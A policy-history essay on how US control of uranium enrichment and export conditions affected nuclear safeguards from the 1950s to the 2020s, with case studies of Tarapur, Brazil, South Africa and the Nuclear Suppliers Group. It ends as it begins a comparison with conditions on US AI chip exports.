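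The Act committed the United States to supplying fuel reliably to countries with effective non-proliferation policies, and to having enough enrichment capacity for new orders, so that it would not stop taking orders again, as it had in 1974. It also required the president to negotiate an international fuel authority and international storage for used fuel. Until the authority existed, he was to propose a stockpile of low-enriched uranium for up to 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity, enough to fuel a hundred large reactors for a year. These international assurances would go only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards and built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants under their own control.

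Congress was trying to raise the value of inspected supply so that buyers would accept a heavier burden. Three years later, GAO found that the promises either gave other countries little incentive or had not been carried out. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the enrichment plants, was running them at about 40% of capacity while still building a centrifuge plant that would cost $6.4 billion. Because a worldwide surplus of enrichment was on the way, a promise of spare American capacity was worth little to buyers.

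Other sellers did not want to compete with an international fuel authority, or to let customers, who would outnumber them, control it. American officials scaled the plan back to an emergency reserve for countries whose contracted deliveries failed. Carter had also offered in 1977 to store limited amounts of foreign used fuel as an alternative to reprocessing. By 1981 the United States had taken none from commercial reactors, and it had no settled plan for its own used fuel.

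GAO found that foreign customers doubted American reliability mainly because export licences and approvals were slow and uncertain, a problem that extra capacity would not fix. The Act was supposed to speed up licensing, but it also added conditions that officials had to check before each export. The United States was offering fuel that the market could already provide, while making its own deliveries less predictable.

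### How other countries responded

In 1978 the United States had cooperation agreements with 25 countries, Euratom and the IAEA. By January 1981 it had renegotiated or amended four of them, those with Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA. American officials had started with partners likely to agree, hoping that early successes would help with the rest. Agreements with 17 countries and Euratom remained unchanged.

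This makes the effort look less successful than it was. Officials told GAO that twelve of the partners with unrevised agreements already had full-scope safeguards and had given the United States consent rights over reprocessing, transfer of material to other countries, or both. Revising their agreements would have changed fairly little. The serious failures were among the countries that worried Washington most. Israel, for example, initialled a draft agreement in 1976 but declined to conclude a revised one that Washington presented in 1979. It operated an unsafeguarded nuclear facility that American officials believed could make 6 kg of plutonium a year, about enough for one bomb.

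Euratom refused to renegotiate within the month, and the United States stopped its nuclear exports to the community in the spring of 1978. In July Euratom agreed to "discuss" its agreements, provided the talks left out reprocessing until an international study of the fuel cycle had finished. Washington accepted and exports resumed. The study ended in February 1980 without supporting the American case against reprocessing. Euratom still would not negotiate, and first Carter and then President Reagan extended its exemption for a year. Some officials thought the annual decision only irritated the Europeans. Euratom had also held out against the United States, its main supplier, twenty years earlier, when it won the right to inspect itself, but the United States had not stopped deliveries then.

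### The fear of losing fuel

A fuel cut-off could do less harm than one might expect, at least at first. In *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a study for the Department of Energy, Neff and Jacoby (1979) pointed out that a light-water reactor replaces only a fifth to a third of its fuel each year and that each reload takes more than twenty months to prepare. Utilities and fuel companies also held large stocks. Most major nuclear countries could keep their reactors running for three to six years without new uranium, and for up to several years without new enrichment.

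A supplier that stops deliveries therefore gives its customer a long time to find another supplier before any power station has to close. Other customers, meanwhile, start to worry about their own contracts. Neff and Jacoby thought the longer-term worry mattered more: whether a country could buy fuel over the next ten or twenty years on acceptable terms and trust the seller to honour them. Recent events had given countries reason to worry. The United States had stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974, Australia had stayed out of the uranium market from 1972 to 1976, and in 1977 Canada had withheld uranium that Japan and others had already contracted to buy.

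A country could protect itself by building its own enrichment plant, or by moving quickly to reprocessing and breeder reactors, which would reduce its need for imported uranium. Either would bring it closer to having material for weapons. Neff and Jacoby warned that new conditions meant to slow the spread of such plants could make buyers feel less secure and give them another reason to build. They expected the outlook for fuel supply to be good if suppliers agreed on uniform conditions, but expected both fuel security and non-proliferation to suffer if suppliers continued to disagree.

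Fear of a cut-off cannot explain every such plant. The Urenco countries and France had committed themselves to enrichment before 1974, and breeder programmes also appealed to governments with little uranium of their own. But the fear strengthened the domestic case for these projects, and buyers who did not object to inspection shared it. In 1980 Taiwan, which until then had bought only American reactors, asked for international bids for two more. To protect itself against a change in US policy, it wanted each bidder's government to promise export licences and 40 years of enriched fuel. It also wanted those governments to agree to international safeguards.

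Lost customers should show up in reactor sales. The averages below are calculated from GAO's annual figures for exports to non-communist countries.

| Period | US exports per year | Other sellers' exports per year | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | 5,400 megawatts | 900 megawatts | 86% |
| 1974–77 | 3,900 megawatts | 4,700 megawatts | 45% |
| 1978–80 | 1,300 megawatts | 2,000 megawatts | 39% |

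Most of the fall in the American share came before the Act. After 1978 the whole market shrank, and other sellers' annual sales also fell by more than half, so customers switching suppliers cannot fully explain the drop in American exports. GAO concluded that US policy had influenced some purchases, but that nobody could separate its effect from those of finance, reactor type and growing competition.

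Argentina's choice of reactor shows how hard it is to isolate the Act's effect. After the Act, Argentina ordered a heavy-water reactor from West Germany, and the US Department of Commerce thought it had chosen that type to avoid trouble over enriched fuel. If so, Argentina was using natural uranium to escape US leverage, as countries could in the 1950s. But it had plenty of its own uranium and had bought similar reactors before, so it might have made the same choice without the Act. The Act more clearly affected a smaller contract, worth about $60 million, for the reactor vessel and other parts. An American company, Combustion Engineering, had been a leading contender, but Argentina had not accepted full-scope safeguards and a German firm got the work.

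### Tarapur

India's power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, is the best test of what happened to inspections when a country that bought American fuel changed supplier. Its two reactors, built by General Electric's international arm, used enriched uranium. India had resisted safeguards throughout the 1950s but accepted them for Tarapur in its August 1963 agreement with the United States.

India accepted safeguards even though France was willing to sell it reactors without them, according to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, a study published by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. India turned the French down because the US Export-Import Bank offered it a favourable loan. For a country with little foreign currency, cheap credit on a large power station could easily outweigh the nuisance of inspection. The United States obtained India's consent by making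 a better offer, so its monopoly on enriched fuel cannot be the whole reason India signed.

The burden on India was also limited, because inspectors would cover Tarapur and its fuel while CIRUS and India's reprocessing plant stayed outside safeguards. IAEA rules did not yet extend to reactors as large as Tarapur's, so India and the United States agreed to ask the agency to take over inspections later. The agreement between the IAEA, India and the United States entered into force on 27 January 1971, when the station was already running.

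Tarapur supplied no plutonium for the 1974 explosion, so India could say that it had kept the Tarapur agreement. American fuel kept coming for some years, though sources disagree about when it stopped. In *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, the Indian critic Chellaney (2010) puts the cut-off in the mid-1970s, which is probably too early. The Congressional Research Service says in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* that exports stopped a few years after the test, and GAO reported in 1981 that Washington had approved some shipments despite fierce argument. Pakistan was complaining at the time that the United States still supplied India while criticising Pakistan's own programme.

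India rejected the new condition that it put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. It called this discriminatory because countries with recognised nuclear arsenals did not have to do the same. It also argued that the United States had promised in 1963 to fuel Tarapur and could not pass a law fifteen years later to add a condition. The IAEA was already inspecting the station, so refusing the fuel would put pressure on India over plants that the United States had not supplied.

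In 1982 the two governments resolved the dispute by having France take over as supplier. A press report reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education dates the French fuel from 1983 and says that the United States asked France to supply it under the 1963 agreement. *France stops supply of uranium* (1993), an article in the Indian magazine *Down To Earth*, gives 1977, but that date does not fit the American shipments and continuing dispute that GAO described. The United States was thus helping India obtain fuel that its own law prevented it from selling. It had good reason to help, because if the agreement had collapsed, India could have claimed that its promises on safeguards and used fuel no longer applied.

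France supplied Tarapur's fuel under the old US–India agreement, and the IAEA kept inspecting the plant. *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, a mid-1980s paper by the Wisconsin Project, an American arms-control group, still counted uranium then being prepared for Tarapur as fuel under that agreement. France did not require India to accept full-scope safeguards, and India kept running its other plants without them.

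In July 1993 France announced that it would stop supplying fuel when the agreement expired that October, and some Indian officials thought it was trying to push India into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then the main suppliers had agreed to make full-scope safeguards a condition of new sales. The agreement expired on 24 October, and the 1971 safeguards agreement expired with it. According to another report reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education, India's Atomic Energy Commission had argued beforehand that the expiry would free Tarapur from inspection and let India reprocess the used fuel. An American official replied that India would have no legal right to reprocess it.

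At this point nobody was supplying Tarapur, and no treaty required India to admit inspectors. India still exchanged letters with the IAEA to keep safeguards in place, first as an interim measure and then under the IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994). In August 1993 India had told the agency that it intended to run the station for many more years, which would require more imported fuel. It probably accepted inspection because no likely seller would have supplied an uninspected station, although relations with the United States and the dispute over the used fuel may also have mattered. China supplied fuel in the mid-1990s, and Russia later did too.

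| Period | Fuel for Tarapur | Inspection of Tarapur | Full-scope safeguards in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–1970 | United States | under the US–India agreement | not required |
| 1971–1982 | United States, with growing delays | IAEA | required by US law from 1980, refused |
| 1983–1993 | France | IAEA, under the same agreement | not required by France |
| From late 1993 | none at first, then China and Russia | IAEA, under agreements with India alone | still refused |

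Changing supplier freed India from the stricter American demand but left the original inspections in place. The stricter demand mattered more for limiting the spread of weapons, because it covered the plants that could make plutonium for bombs. Inspectors at Tarapur could assure the United States that its fuel was not going into weapons, but India could make plutonium elsewhere.

India was already refusing full-scope safeguards in 1980 and 1981, before it had France as a replacement supplier. Suppose, in the invented units used earlier, that inspecting Tarapur imposes a burden of 5 on India and inspecting everything imposes one of 80, because it would end the weapons option. India tolerates a burden of up to 40 with no rival seller and up to 10 with one, so in both cases it accepts the Tarapur inspections and refuses the wider ones. India's conduct fits this example, and fuel for one power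 station was little to offer in exchange for giving up the bomb. The French supply may have changed only how much electricity India lost by refusing.

Tarapur also changed what India asked for later. In 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India and to ask Congress to change the law. In March 2006 India offered to keep each civilian plant under safeguards for life if it could be sure of fuel for just as long. *The Heart of the Matter*, an article in the news magazine Outlook India, recalls India's "bitter memories" of Tarapur in explaining these terms. India's safeguards agreement for its civilian plants entered into force in May 2009. India accepted wider and longer-lasting inspection than it had in 1963, but its military plants remained closed to inspectors. The United States also gave some ground on reprocessing, agreeing in 2010 that India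 could reprocess American-supplied fuel in two new plants under IAEA inspection. Chellaney complained, however, that Washington could still suspend its consent.

### South Africa and Brazil

South Africa lost American supplies before India did. The United States made no nuclear exports to it after 1975 and told it that further cooperation would require full-scope safeguards and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1976 South Africa ordered two power reactors from France. General Electric had been its first choice but withdrew after its consortium with a European firm broke up. GAO found that non-proliferation policy had not decided who won the order. By then, South Africa's racial policies had made it doubtful that any American company could obtain government loan guarantees or an export licence.

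France supplied the reactors under IAEA safeguards, and they started up in 1984 on fuel bought in Europe. As at Tarapur, the power station still had inspectors after changing suppliers, but South Africa's own enrichment plant had none. The government had announced an enrichment process in 1970, five years before American exports ended, so the cut-off cannot have started the programme, though it must have strengthened the case for continuing. The plant later made uranium for a small number of bombs, which South Africa dismantled before joining the treaty in 1991.

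In Brazil, the shortage of American enrichment did more damage than American conditions did. Brazil began to doubt that it could rely on the United States after the AEC stopped taking new enrichment orders. It also wanted a complete nuclear industry, but the United States refused to export enrichment technology. According to GAO, these considerations led Brazil to its 1975 deal with West Germany for reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. American companies could have competed to supply the reactors, but they could not offer the enrichment and reprocessing technology.

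The German deal required IAEA safeguards only on what West Germany supplied, whereas the 1978 Act required Brazil to open its other nuclear activities to inspection as well if it wanted American exports. In January 1981 American officials were still discussing what assurances Brazil would have to give for those exports to continue, but Brazil already had a contract with Urenco for later deliveries. In 1987 the Brazilian government announced that a separate national programme, outside safeguards, had succeeded in enriching uranium. An American monopoly on fuel could not have prevented Brazil from developing this technology, though it might have allowed the United States to respond by leaving Brazil's power reactors idle.

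### Drove buyers away, or bought time?

Critics of the Act have considerable evidence. Some foreign customers told the Department of Energy that they were ending enrichment contracts because they wanted security of supply and expected the Act to delay their export licences. European officials told GAO that changing export conditions were making their companies diversify and invest in their own plants. The United States lost business and with it some of the influence it was trying to use. Meanwhile, India, Israel, South Africa and Brazil kept the uninspected parts of their programmes.

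The timing weakens the critics' case, however. The European enrichment ventures, Brazil's deal with West Germany, South Africa's enrichment programme and most of the fall in the American share of reactor sales all came before 1978. The closed order book, which had nothing to do with safeguards, did more to push customers away than the Act did. The United States already had a reputation as an unreliable supplier, and the Act confirmed it.

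The argument for the Act is that it slowed some programmes and helped make full-scope safeguards a normal condition of trade. By 1981 twelve more countries had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Spain was moving towards safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and the expected rush to build enrichment and reprocessing plants had eased somewhat. GAO could not tell how much of this was due to American policy. The slump in nuclear power would also have made such plants less attractive. There is little sign that the Act delayed India's programme, since India's bomb material did not come from Tarapur.

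Iran is better evidence that pressure could work. From 1974, American negotiators sought a veto over Iran's reprocessing of American-supplied fuel, but they worried that strict terms would drive the Shah to France and West Germany. He did order six reactors from those two countries. Yet after Carter took office promising a tougher policy, Iran's chief negotiator became more flexible and even renounced national reprocessing, according to *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012). The revolution ended the negotiations before it was clear whether Iran would keep to this.

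Cleary studied four such American efforts, in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan, and found a mixed record. He thought governments were most likely to give up these plants if they considered their relationship with Washington vital and believed the plants would endanger it. Fuel was only a small part of that relationship. He also found that Washington often put other aims first. The United States announced in April 1979 that it would phase out aid to Pakistan because of its enrichment plant, then offered aid again after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

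Canada, which felt responsible for the reactor behind India's nuclear explosion, began withholding uranium from countries without full-scope safeguards in 1977, a year before Congress passed the Act. Australia's export controls were stricter than the American ones, and both Canada and Australia demanded consent rights even over uranium they sold to the United States. Together, the three countries could deny a buyer much of the world's uranium and enrichment. But a buyer needed only one willing seller of each, and through the 1980s France and West Germany still sold to countries that refused full-scope safeguards. France stopped supplying Tarapur in 1993, thirteen years after the American deadline. By then it was making much the same demand that India had refused from the United States.

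## Why inspection outlasted the monopoly, 1968–2026

Inspection spread even as Urenco, Eurodif and the Soviet Union won customers from the United States, which suggests that governments had not accepted inspectors only because nobody else would sell them enriched uranium. In 1963 India agreed to inspection of only one power station. By 1992 the main Western exporters and Russia had all made full-scope safeguards a condition of new sales to countries without nuclear weapons.

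American leverage may still have helped. Bell and colleagues (2023) credit leverage over civil nuclear programmes with helping the United States limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But they also credit collaboration with Moscow and efforts to persuade reluctant governments to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### A duty that follows the buyer

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. It also bars members from supplying nuclear material or equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply.

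Under the older agreements, a country could in principle escape inspection by switching suppliers. Suppose inspection of all its plants would impose a burden of 15, in the invented units used earlier. The country would accept that burden from a monopolist, because its limit is 40, but refuse it once a rival's offer of uninspected fuel lowered the limit to 10. If it had joined the treaty in the meantime, inspectors would come whoever supplied the fuel, unless the country left the treaty or cheated.

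The treaty could therefore have preserved a result that the monopoly had first obtained. The timing fits, because governments negotiated it in the 1960s and it took effect a year before the first Soviet enrichment contract with France. Hibbs and McGoldrick (2013), in *A Realistic and Effective Policy on Sensitive Nuclear Activities*, argue that countries joining the treaty followed the United States because it led the world in nuclear technology and they expected to benefit. McGoldrick knew the subject well from negotiating nuclear agreements for the State Department, but this is a judgement made 45 years later, not a record of why any particular government signed.

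The need for American fuel can't explain why most countries signed the treaty. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) counted 31 countries with working power reactors, whereas about 190 have joined the treaty. The others had no power reactors to fuel, and inspection was a small burden because they had little to inspect. The treaty also promised that neighbours who joined would be under the same inspection, which no American fuel contract could do. The monopoly explanation is more plausible for industrial countries such as Japan and West Germany, which needed the fuel and had large programmes to open to inspectors, though both also depended on the United States for their defence.

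In the mid-1970s the treaty still had large gaps. France, India and Pakistan had refused to join, and West Germany was slow to ratify. Its article on exports covered material and equipment but not know-how. A committee of exporters under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, had drawn up a list of goods that required safeguards, but France was not a member. American officials warned in March 1974 that other sellers might ignore the list if they expected France to undercut them. Western sellers had the same problem when they tried to form a common front in 1959.

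### France and the suppliers' group

India's nuclear explosion two months later persuaded the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, to try again. In June he admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on the heavy water for India's reactor had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). He chose a small, quiet meeting of the most advanced sellers over a large public conference. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. The seven countries first met in London in April 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

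Washington needed France most, because West Germany would not take part without it and Japan was unlikely to. Kissinger's advisers thought they had some leverage, since France depended on American highly enriched uranium for its civilian programme. But Kissinger made the concessions. Before the group first met, he promised the French that it would leave existing contracts alone, meet in confidence and decide by consensus, which gave France a veto.

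By November 1975 the seven had settled the text of the guidelines they adopted the following year. A buyer had to promise not to make nuclear explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on what it bought, protect it physically and follow rules on passing it on. It could not use an imported enrichment plant to enrich uranium above 20% without the seller's consent. Sellers would use "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, but the guidelines did not forbid such sales.

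The sellers could not agree on full-scope safeguards. When Canada argued for them in September 1975, France replied that they would in effect impose the treaty's obligations on countries that had refused them. France was one of those countries. It considered the treaty discriminatory, and it also feared that developing countries would see the group as a cartel. Ian Stewart, who used newly released British files for *Finally a functional regime* (2025), found that British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour that summer and expected two more to follow if France did, so by their count France alone was holding up agreement.

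British officials looked for a way round the French objection. Under one scheme, safeguards would spread by "contamination", so that any plant that handled inspected material would come under inspection. A country could have kept a purely domestic programme closed to inspectors, but only if no inspected material passed through it. The Americans doubted that France would accept even this, though they hoped it might make a compromise look better.

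President Carter's government dropped Kissinger's caution in 1977 and pressed for full-scope safeguards. France and West Germany still refused, and France talked of leaving the suppliers' group or opposing further meetings. Carter's officials cared more about reprocessing, and they moved that argument to the separate international study of the fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, who ran the policy, later told Stewart that this had shelved the question of full-scope safeguards. The group met in full in September 1977, and a working group met in mid-1978. The members then did not meet again until 1991, though their published guidelines remained in use.

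The guidelines did not cover ordinary industrial goods that also had nuclear uses, and Pakistan took advantage of this. A. Q. Khan had passed Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1974, and by 1977 he was buying parts from Urenco's suppliers in Europe. European enrichment had thus given Pakistan a route to a bomb. As early as 1976 Britain suspected that Pakistan was seeking inverters, electrical devices that can drive centrifuges but also run lifts and other machinery. Britain did not decide to control their export until late 1978, and it then had to ask other manufacturing countries one by one to do the same.

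Stewart thinks the suppliers' group would probably have coordinated such controls if it had kept meeting. That is plausible, but Britain had its own reasons to avoid the group. It did not want Moscow to exploit the affair or Pakistan to move closer to the Soviet Union, and it knew that France preferred informal contacts. Regular meetings would have made cooperation easier, but they would not have resolved Britain's concerns about the Soviet Union or changed France's preference.

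### Agreement in 1992

The group met again in The Hague in March 1991. Stewart names the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme as the main reason. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspection of the plants it declared, while building others in secret. Sellers learned from its purchases that a buyer could follow their existing rules and still buy what it needed to make a bomb.

Iraq was one of several causes. A committee at the treaty's 1990 review conference had already called on sellers to require full-scope safeguards, and the United States and Germany had adopted the condition on their own. Carlton Thorne, the American official who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, denied that Iraq had suddenly revealed that problem, but he gave the Gulf War much of the credit for quick agreement. France also changed its position, letting others know by March 1991 that it was ready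 to accept full-scope safeguards and joining the treaty in August 1992.

At a meeting in Warsaw in April 1992, the members agreed to require full-scope safeguards for all significant new exports to countries without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for safety and existing contracts. They also adopted controls on dual-use goods and agreed to tell one another about refused licences, so that a buyer could not simply take a rejected order elsewhere.

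American market power explains little of France's change of position. The United States was a much larger enricher than France in 1975, when France refused the condition, and France accepted it after Eurodif had been selling fuel for over a decade. Stewart puts more weight on the end of the Cold War, which weakened the case for General de Gaulle's policy of independence from both blocs, and on France's wish to launch its own disarmament initiatives. Most other sellers had also adopted some form of the condition by then, so France had less business to lose by joining them.

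Other members of the group soon complained that Russia was breaking its commitment to the common terms by agreeing to supply India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power station. In 2008 the group exempted India from the full-scope condition at the request of the United States, which had done the most to establish that condition.

### A rival that wanted inspectors

Soviet enrichment could have done more damage to inspection than French uranium, because Moscow had the plants to supply fuel on a large scale and little need to please Washington. The Soviet Union undercut American prices but did not try to win customers by exempting them from inspection. When American officials planned the suppliers' group in 1974, they assumed the Soviet Union should be in it from the start. It had co-sponsored the treaty and followed the treaty's norms in nuclear trade. In 1977 the Soviet Union, Britain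 and West Germany wanted further meetings, but France did not.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman say the United States and the Soviet Union "colluded" to stop other states from getting the bomb. Both governments wanted to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small, and each had allies whose ambitions worried the other. Their collusion explains why suppliers competing for fuel contracts did not compete to offer the weakest safeguards. In a roundtable published by ISSF, which reviews security scholarship, Coe criticised Miller for neglecting the Soviet role.

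The shared aim was weaker when influence over a large neutral country was at stake. Eliza Gheorghe shows in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that India used each superpower's fear of the other to bargain in the 1950s. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, visited Moscow in July 1955 while the Americans were arranging to help with a reactor near Bombay. Indian officials neither confirmed nor denied a Soviet deal, and later volunteered details of what Moscow could offer. An American firm, Vitro International, contributed to the design of the reprocessing plant that separated India's first plutonium in 1964, apparently without needing an export licence.

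### What the data can show

Political scientists have tested whether dependence on foreign suppliers restrains countries, but most measure weapons programmes rather than consent to inspection. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about the monopoly explanation. If dependence kept governments from seeking a bomb, it probably also made them more willing to accept inspectors.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, American sanctions had deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes but had failed to stop programmes already under way. He used a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset on American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

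On this account, the deterrent effect of sanctions is hard to see because the countries that appear in the record are the ones most likely to resist pressure. For example, ten governments might consider building a bomb. Seven depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea for fear of sanctions, while three isolated ones go ahead, suffer sanctions and carry on. An observer who counts only the sanctions imposed will see three failures and no successes, although the threat deterred the other seven governments.

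In this study, dependence means economic and military ties to the United States, not just reliance on it for reactor fuel. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, relied on American protection as well as American reactors. The finding therefore supports the view that dependence restrains governments, but it does not separately measure the effect of fuel.

In a 2017 article more directly about fuel, Miller argues that dependence on imported enriched fuel gives a country with light-water reactors more to lose from sanctions. Power programmes also bring in foreign firms and inspectors, who make a secret weapons effort easier to detect. He compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000, using a database of power reactors and another scholar's list of weapons programmes. Countries with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to seek weapons or, if they did, to succeed.

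Simple counts over a slightly longer period suggest the same thing. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built, began or inherited power reactors without pursuing a bomb. Of the 17 countries that pursued a bomb from 1954 onwards, ten had a power programme at some point during the effort, but only five had one beforehand. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it began pursuing a bomb, and scholars dispute whether it wanted weapons at all.

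We can't conclude from these figures that fuel was the restraint. Governments that want cheap electricity and good relations with foreign suppliers may never have wanted a bomb, and any that do want one may avoid power reactors because reactors attract attention. Miller himself notes that a small secret centrifuge plant is a better route to weapons.

In a statistical analysis of more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with more agreements were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. He also found that suppliers used nuclear help mainly to strengthen alliances and partnerships, with little sign that non-proliferation norms decided who received it. Miller cites Fuhrmann's work on the spread of weapons as part of the conventional view he disputes.

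The two findings may be compatible because they are based on counts of different things. An agreement can cover training or a research reactor, which leaves a country with skills that the supplier cannot take back. A power reactor, by contrast, needs new fuel for decades. If this explains the difference, nuclear trade gives a supplier lasting leverage only when the customer has to keep buying from it.

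Gheorghe studied competition between sellers. She used documents from twenty archives and sources in eight languages to identify the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She compared the number of sellers over time with the number of nuclear-armed states and examined India, South Korea and Romania in detail. In her theory, buyers play competing sellers off against each other unless the great powers can organise the sellers into a cartel. The great powers could not do this while the Cold War was intense, did better once it eased, and did best when the United States had no equal.

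The average intervals in this table are calculated from her totals.

| Period | State of the market, in Gheorghe's account | New nuclear-armed states | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | open competition | 7 | 4.3 years |
| 1975–90 | suppliers' cartel | 2 | 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | stronger cartel under one superpower | 1, while South Africa disarmed | 24 years |

The decline fits her theory, but it is based on few cases, and the starting date exaggerates it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb by the end of 1952, when hardly any international market existed. If the count starts in 1953, the first period has four new nuclear-armed states in 22 years, or one every five and a half years. The slowdown to one every eight years in the next period is then much smaller.

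Gheorghe also calls the suppliers' group highly effective from 1975, whereas Stewart describes an unfinished body that stopped meeting after two and a half years. Much of this disagreement comes from what each examined. Gheorghe counted sales of complete plants, which did become rare. Stewart followed the trade in components, which Pakistan used to build an enrichment plant that no seller would have supplied whole. The suppliers' joint restrictions blocked the easiest way to get a plant, which was to buy it whole, but a country could still build one more slowly from components.

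Gheorghe and Miller disagree about what kept countries from starting weapons programmes. She expects sanctions to fail if a determined buyer can still find a seller of enrichment or reprocessing plants, while he finds that fear of sanctions deterred dependent countries. The data can't easily settle this, because the suppliers' group began in 1975 and Congress passed its sanctions laws between 1975 and 1978. Any later fall in new weapons programmes could be due to either, or to the treaty's growing membership.

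### The United States as a customer

In this century the United States has become a minor exporter of reactors. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, a comparison of American and Russian export policy, counts 33 foreign-built power reactors whose construction began after 2000. American companies supplied four, and Russia and China supplied 19. In the early 1970s the American share, measured by capacity, was 86%.

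The study attributes Russia's lead partly to state support that would be hard for a democracy to sustain, such as the $10 billion in credit Moscow provided for Belarus's first nuclear power station. It also argues that American dominance after the Cold War gave Russia a stronger motive to compete for influence through nuclear exports, whereas Gheorghe expected that dominance to keep the market under control. Both views could be right if Russia competed hard for orders but followed the common safeguards rules.

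The decline in enrichment went further. The last of the old American diffusion plants, at Paducah in Kentucky, closed in 2013, and the study treats this as a complete American exit from the business. Urenco, a European company, still enriches uranium in New Mexico, but American utilities also import much of their enriched fuel. In 2024 the United States banned imports of enriched uranium from Russia, the world's largest producer, but it still depended on them enough to allow waivers for buyers with no workable alternative.

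*Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership* (Brennan 2025) describes plans for the government to help pay for a domestic fuel supply, if Congress provides the money. It also mentions that the navy needs "unobligated" uranium, meaning uranium that the United States has not promised a foreign supplier it will use only for peaceful purposes. The United States once required such promises from its customers and is now restricted by them itself.

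The end of the US monopoly has not brought back uninspected sales on any large scale. By Miller's 2017 count, twelve countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors, and eleven belonged to the suppliers' group, as did all five main reactor exporters. A buyer that belongs to the treaty owes the IAEA access to all its declared nuclear material, whichever country builds its reactor. That obligation applies even if Russia and China impose looser controls than the United States, as critics in Washington often argue. Sellers compete more openly on finance and on services such as taking back used fuel, which Russia offers and many buyers want.

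American leverage looks much weaker when the United States asks for more than other sellers do. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates became the first country to promise, in a legally binding agreement with the United States, not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. Some American officials and experts wanted the same promise from every new partner, to keep these technologies from spreading. The Emirates wanted American cooperation and needed neither technology for its small programme, so it gave up little by agreeing. It also secured the right to ask for new talks if another country in the Middle East got better terms.

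Hibbs and McGoldrick opposed making the promise compulsory. They argued that other sellers would not require it, so buyers who objected would go to Russia, China, South Korea or Japan, and Washington would lose both the sale and its influence over the buyer's programme. Many treaty members also believed that the promise took away a right the treaty gave them. In 2004 the United States had proposed a common rule limiting enrichment and reprocessing to the few countries that already had them, but in 2008 it gave up and accepted criteria that the other suppliers preferred. Its 2013 agreement with Vietnam reportedly relied on a political understanding that Vietnam did not intend to enrich or reprocess.

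Saudi Arabia has tested the American position hardest. It was already reluctant in 2013 to promise not to enrich uranium. In December 2025 Brennan wrote that the American government, to compete with China, was considering letting Saudi Arabia enrich at home. He warned that this could anger the Emirates, which would still be bound by the stricter terms. Nearly all sellers now require full-scope safeguards, so a buyer gains little by shopping around for weaker ones, but only the United States has asked for the ban on enrichment. Brennan proposes agreements that the buyer, the United States and China would all sign, so that the terms would depend less on which country made the sale.

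## Conditions on US AI chips and the growth of other suppliers, 2022–2026

In the 1950s one American agency owned every plant that enriched uranium for foreign buyers. Nobody has comparable control over AI chips. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its chips in California, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type, and uses other tools from American and Japanese companies. Each processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all of this memory.

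American companies are strongest in design and software. Developers have written much of the world's AI code for Nvidia's programming tools, so switching to another company's chip means rewriting and retesting that code. The US government's control over the rest of the supply chain depends largely on the foreign direct product rule, which puts a chip made abroad under US export law if its manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment, as TSMC does. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the latest regulations keep the rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips.

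A buyer therefore can't avoid US conditions by switching from Nvidia to AMD, Google or Amazon. All three are American companies that use TSMC, and Google has long rented out its chips in its own data centres, where it can see who the customers are. A Korean or European start-up that used TSMC could fall under the same rule. Competition between these designers may lower chip prices, but to avoid US conditions a buyer would need chips designed and made in China, and the US claims some authority even over those.

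This control depends on allies, who lose business when they enforce it. ASML expects to earn about 20% of its revenue in China in 2026. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would have American officials negotiate with allied governments over chipmaking equipment and then impose controls on foreign companies directly (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The drafters have softened one provision, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban.

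### From refusing chips to setting conditions

The conditions on American chips vary widely in legal force. Regulations from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bind exporters without a vote in Congress, while Nvidia's own requirements bind only its customers. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
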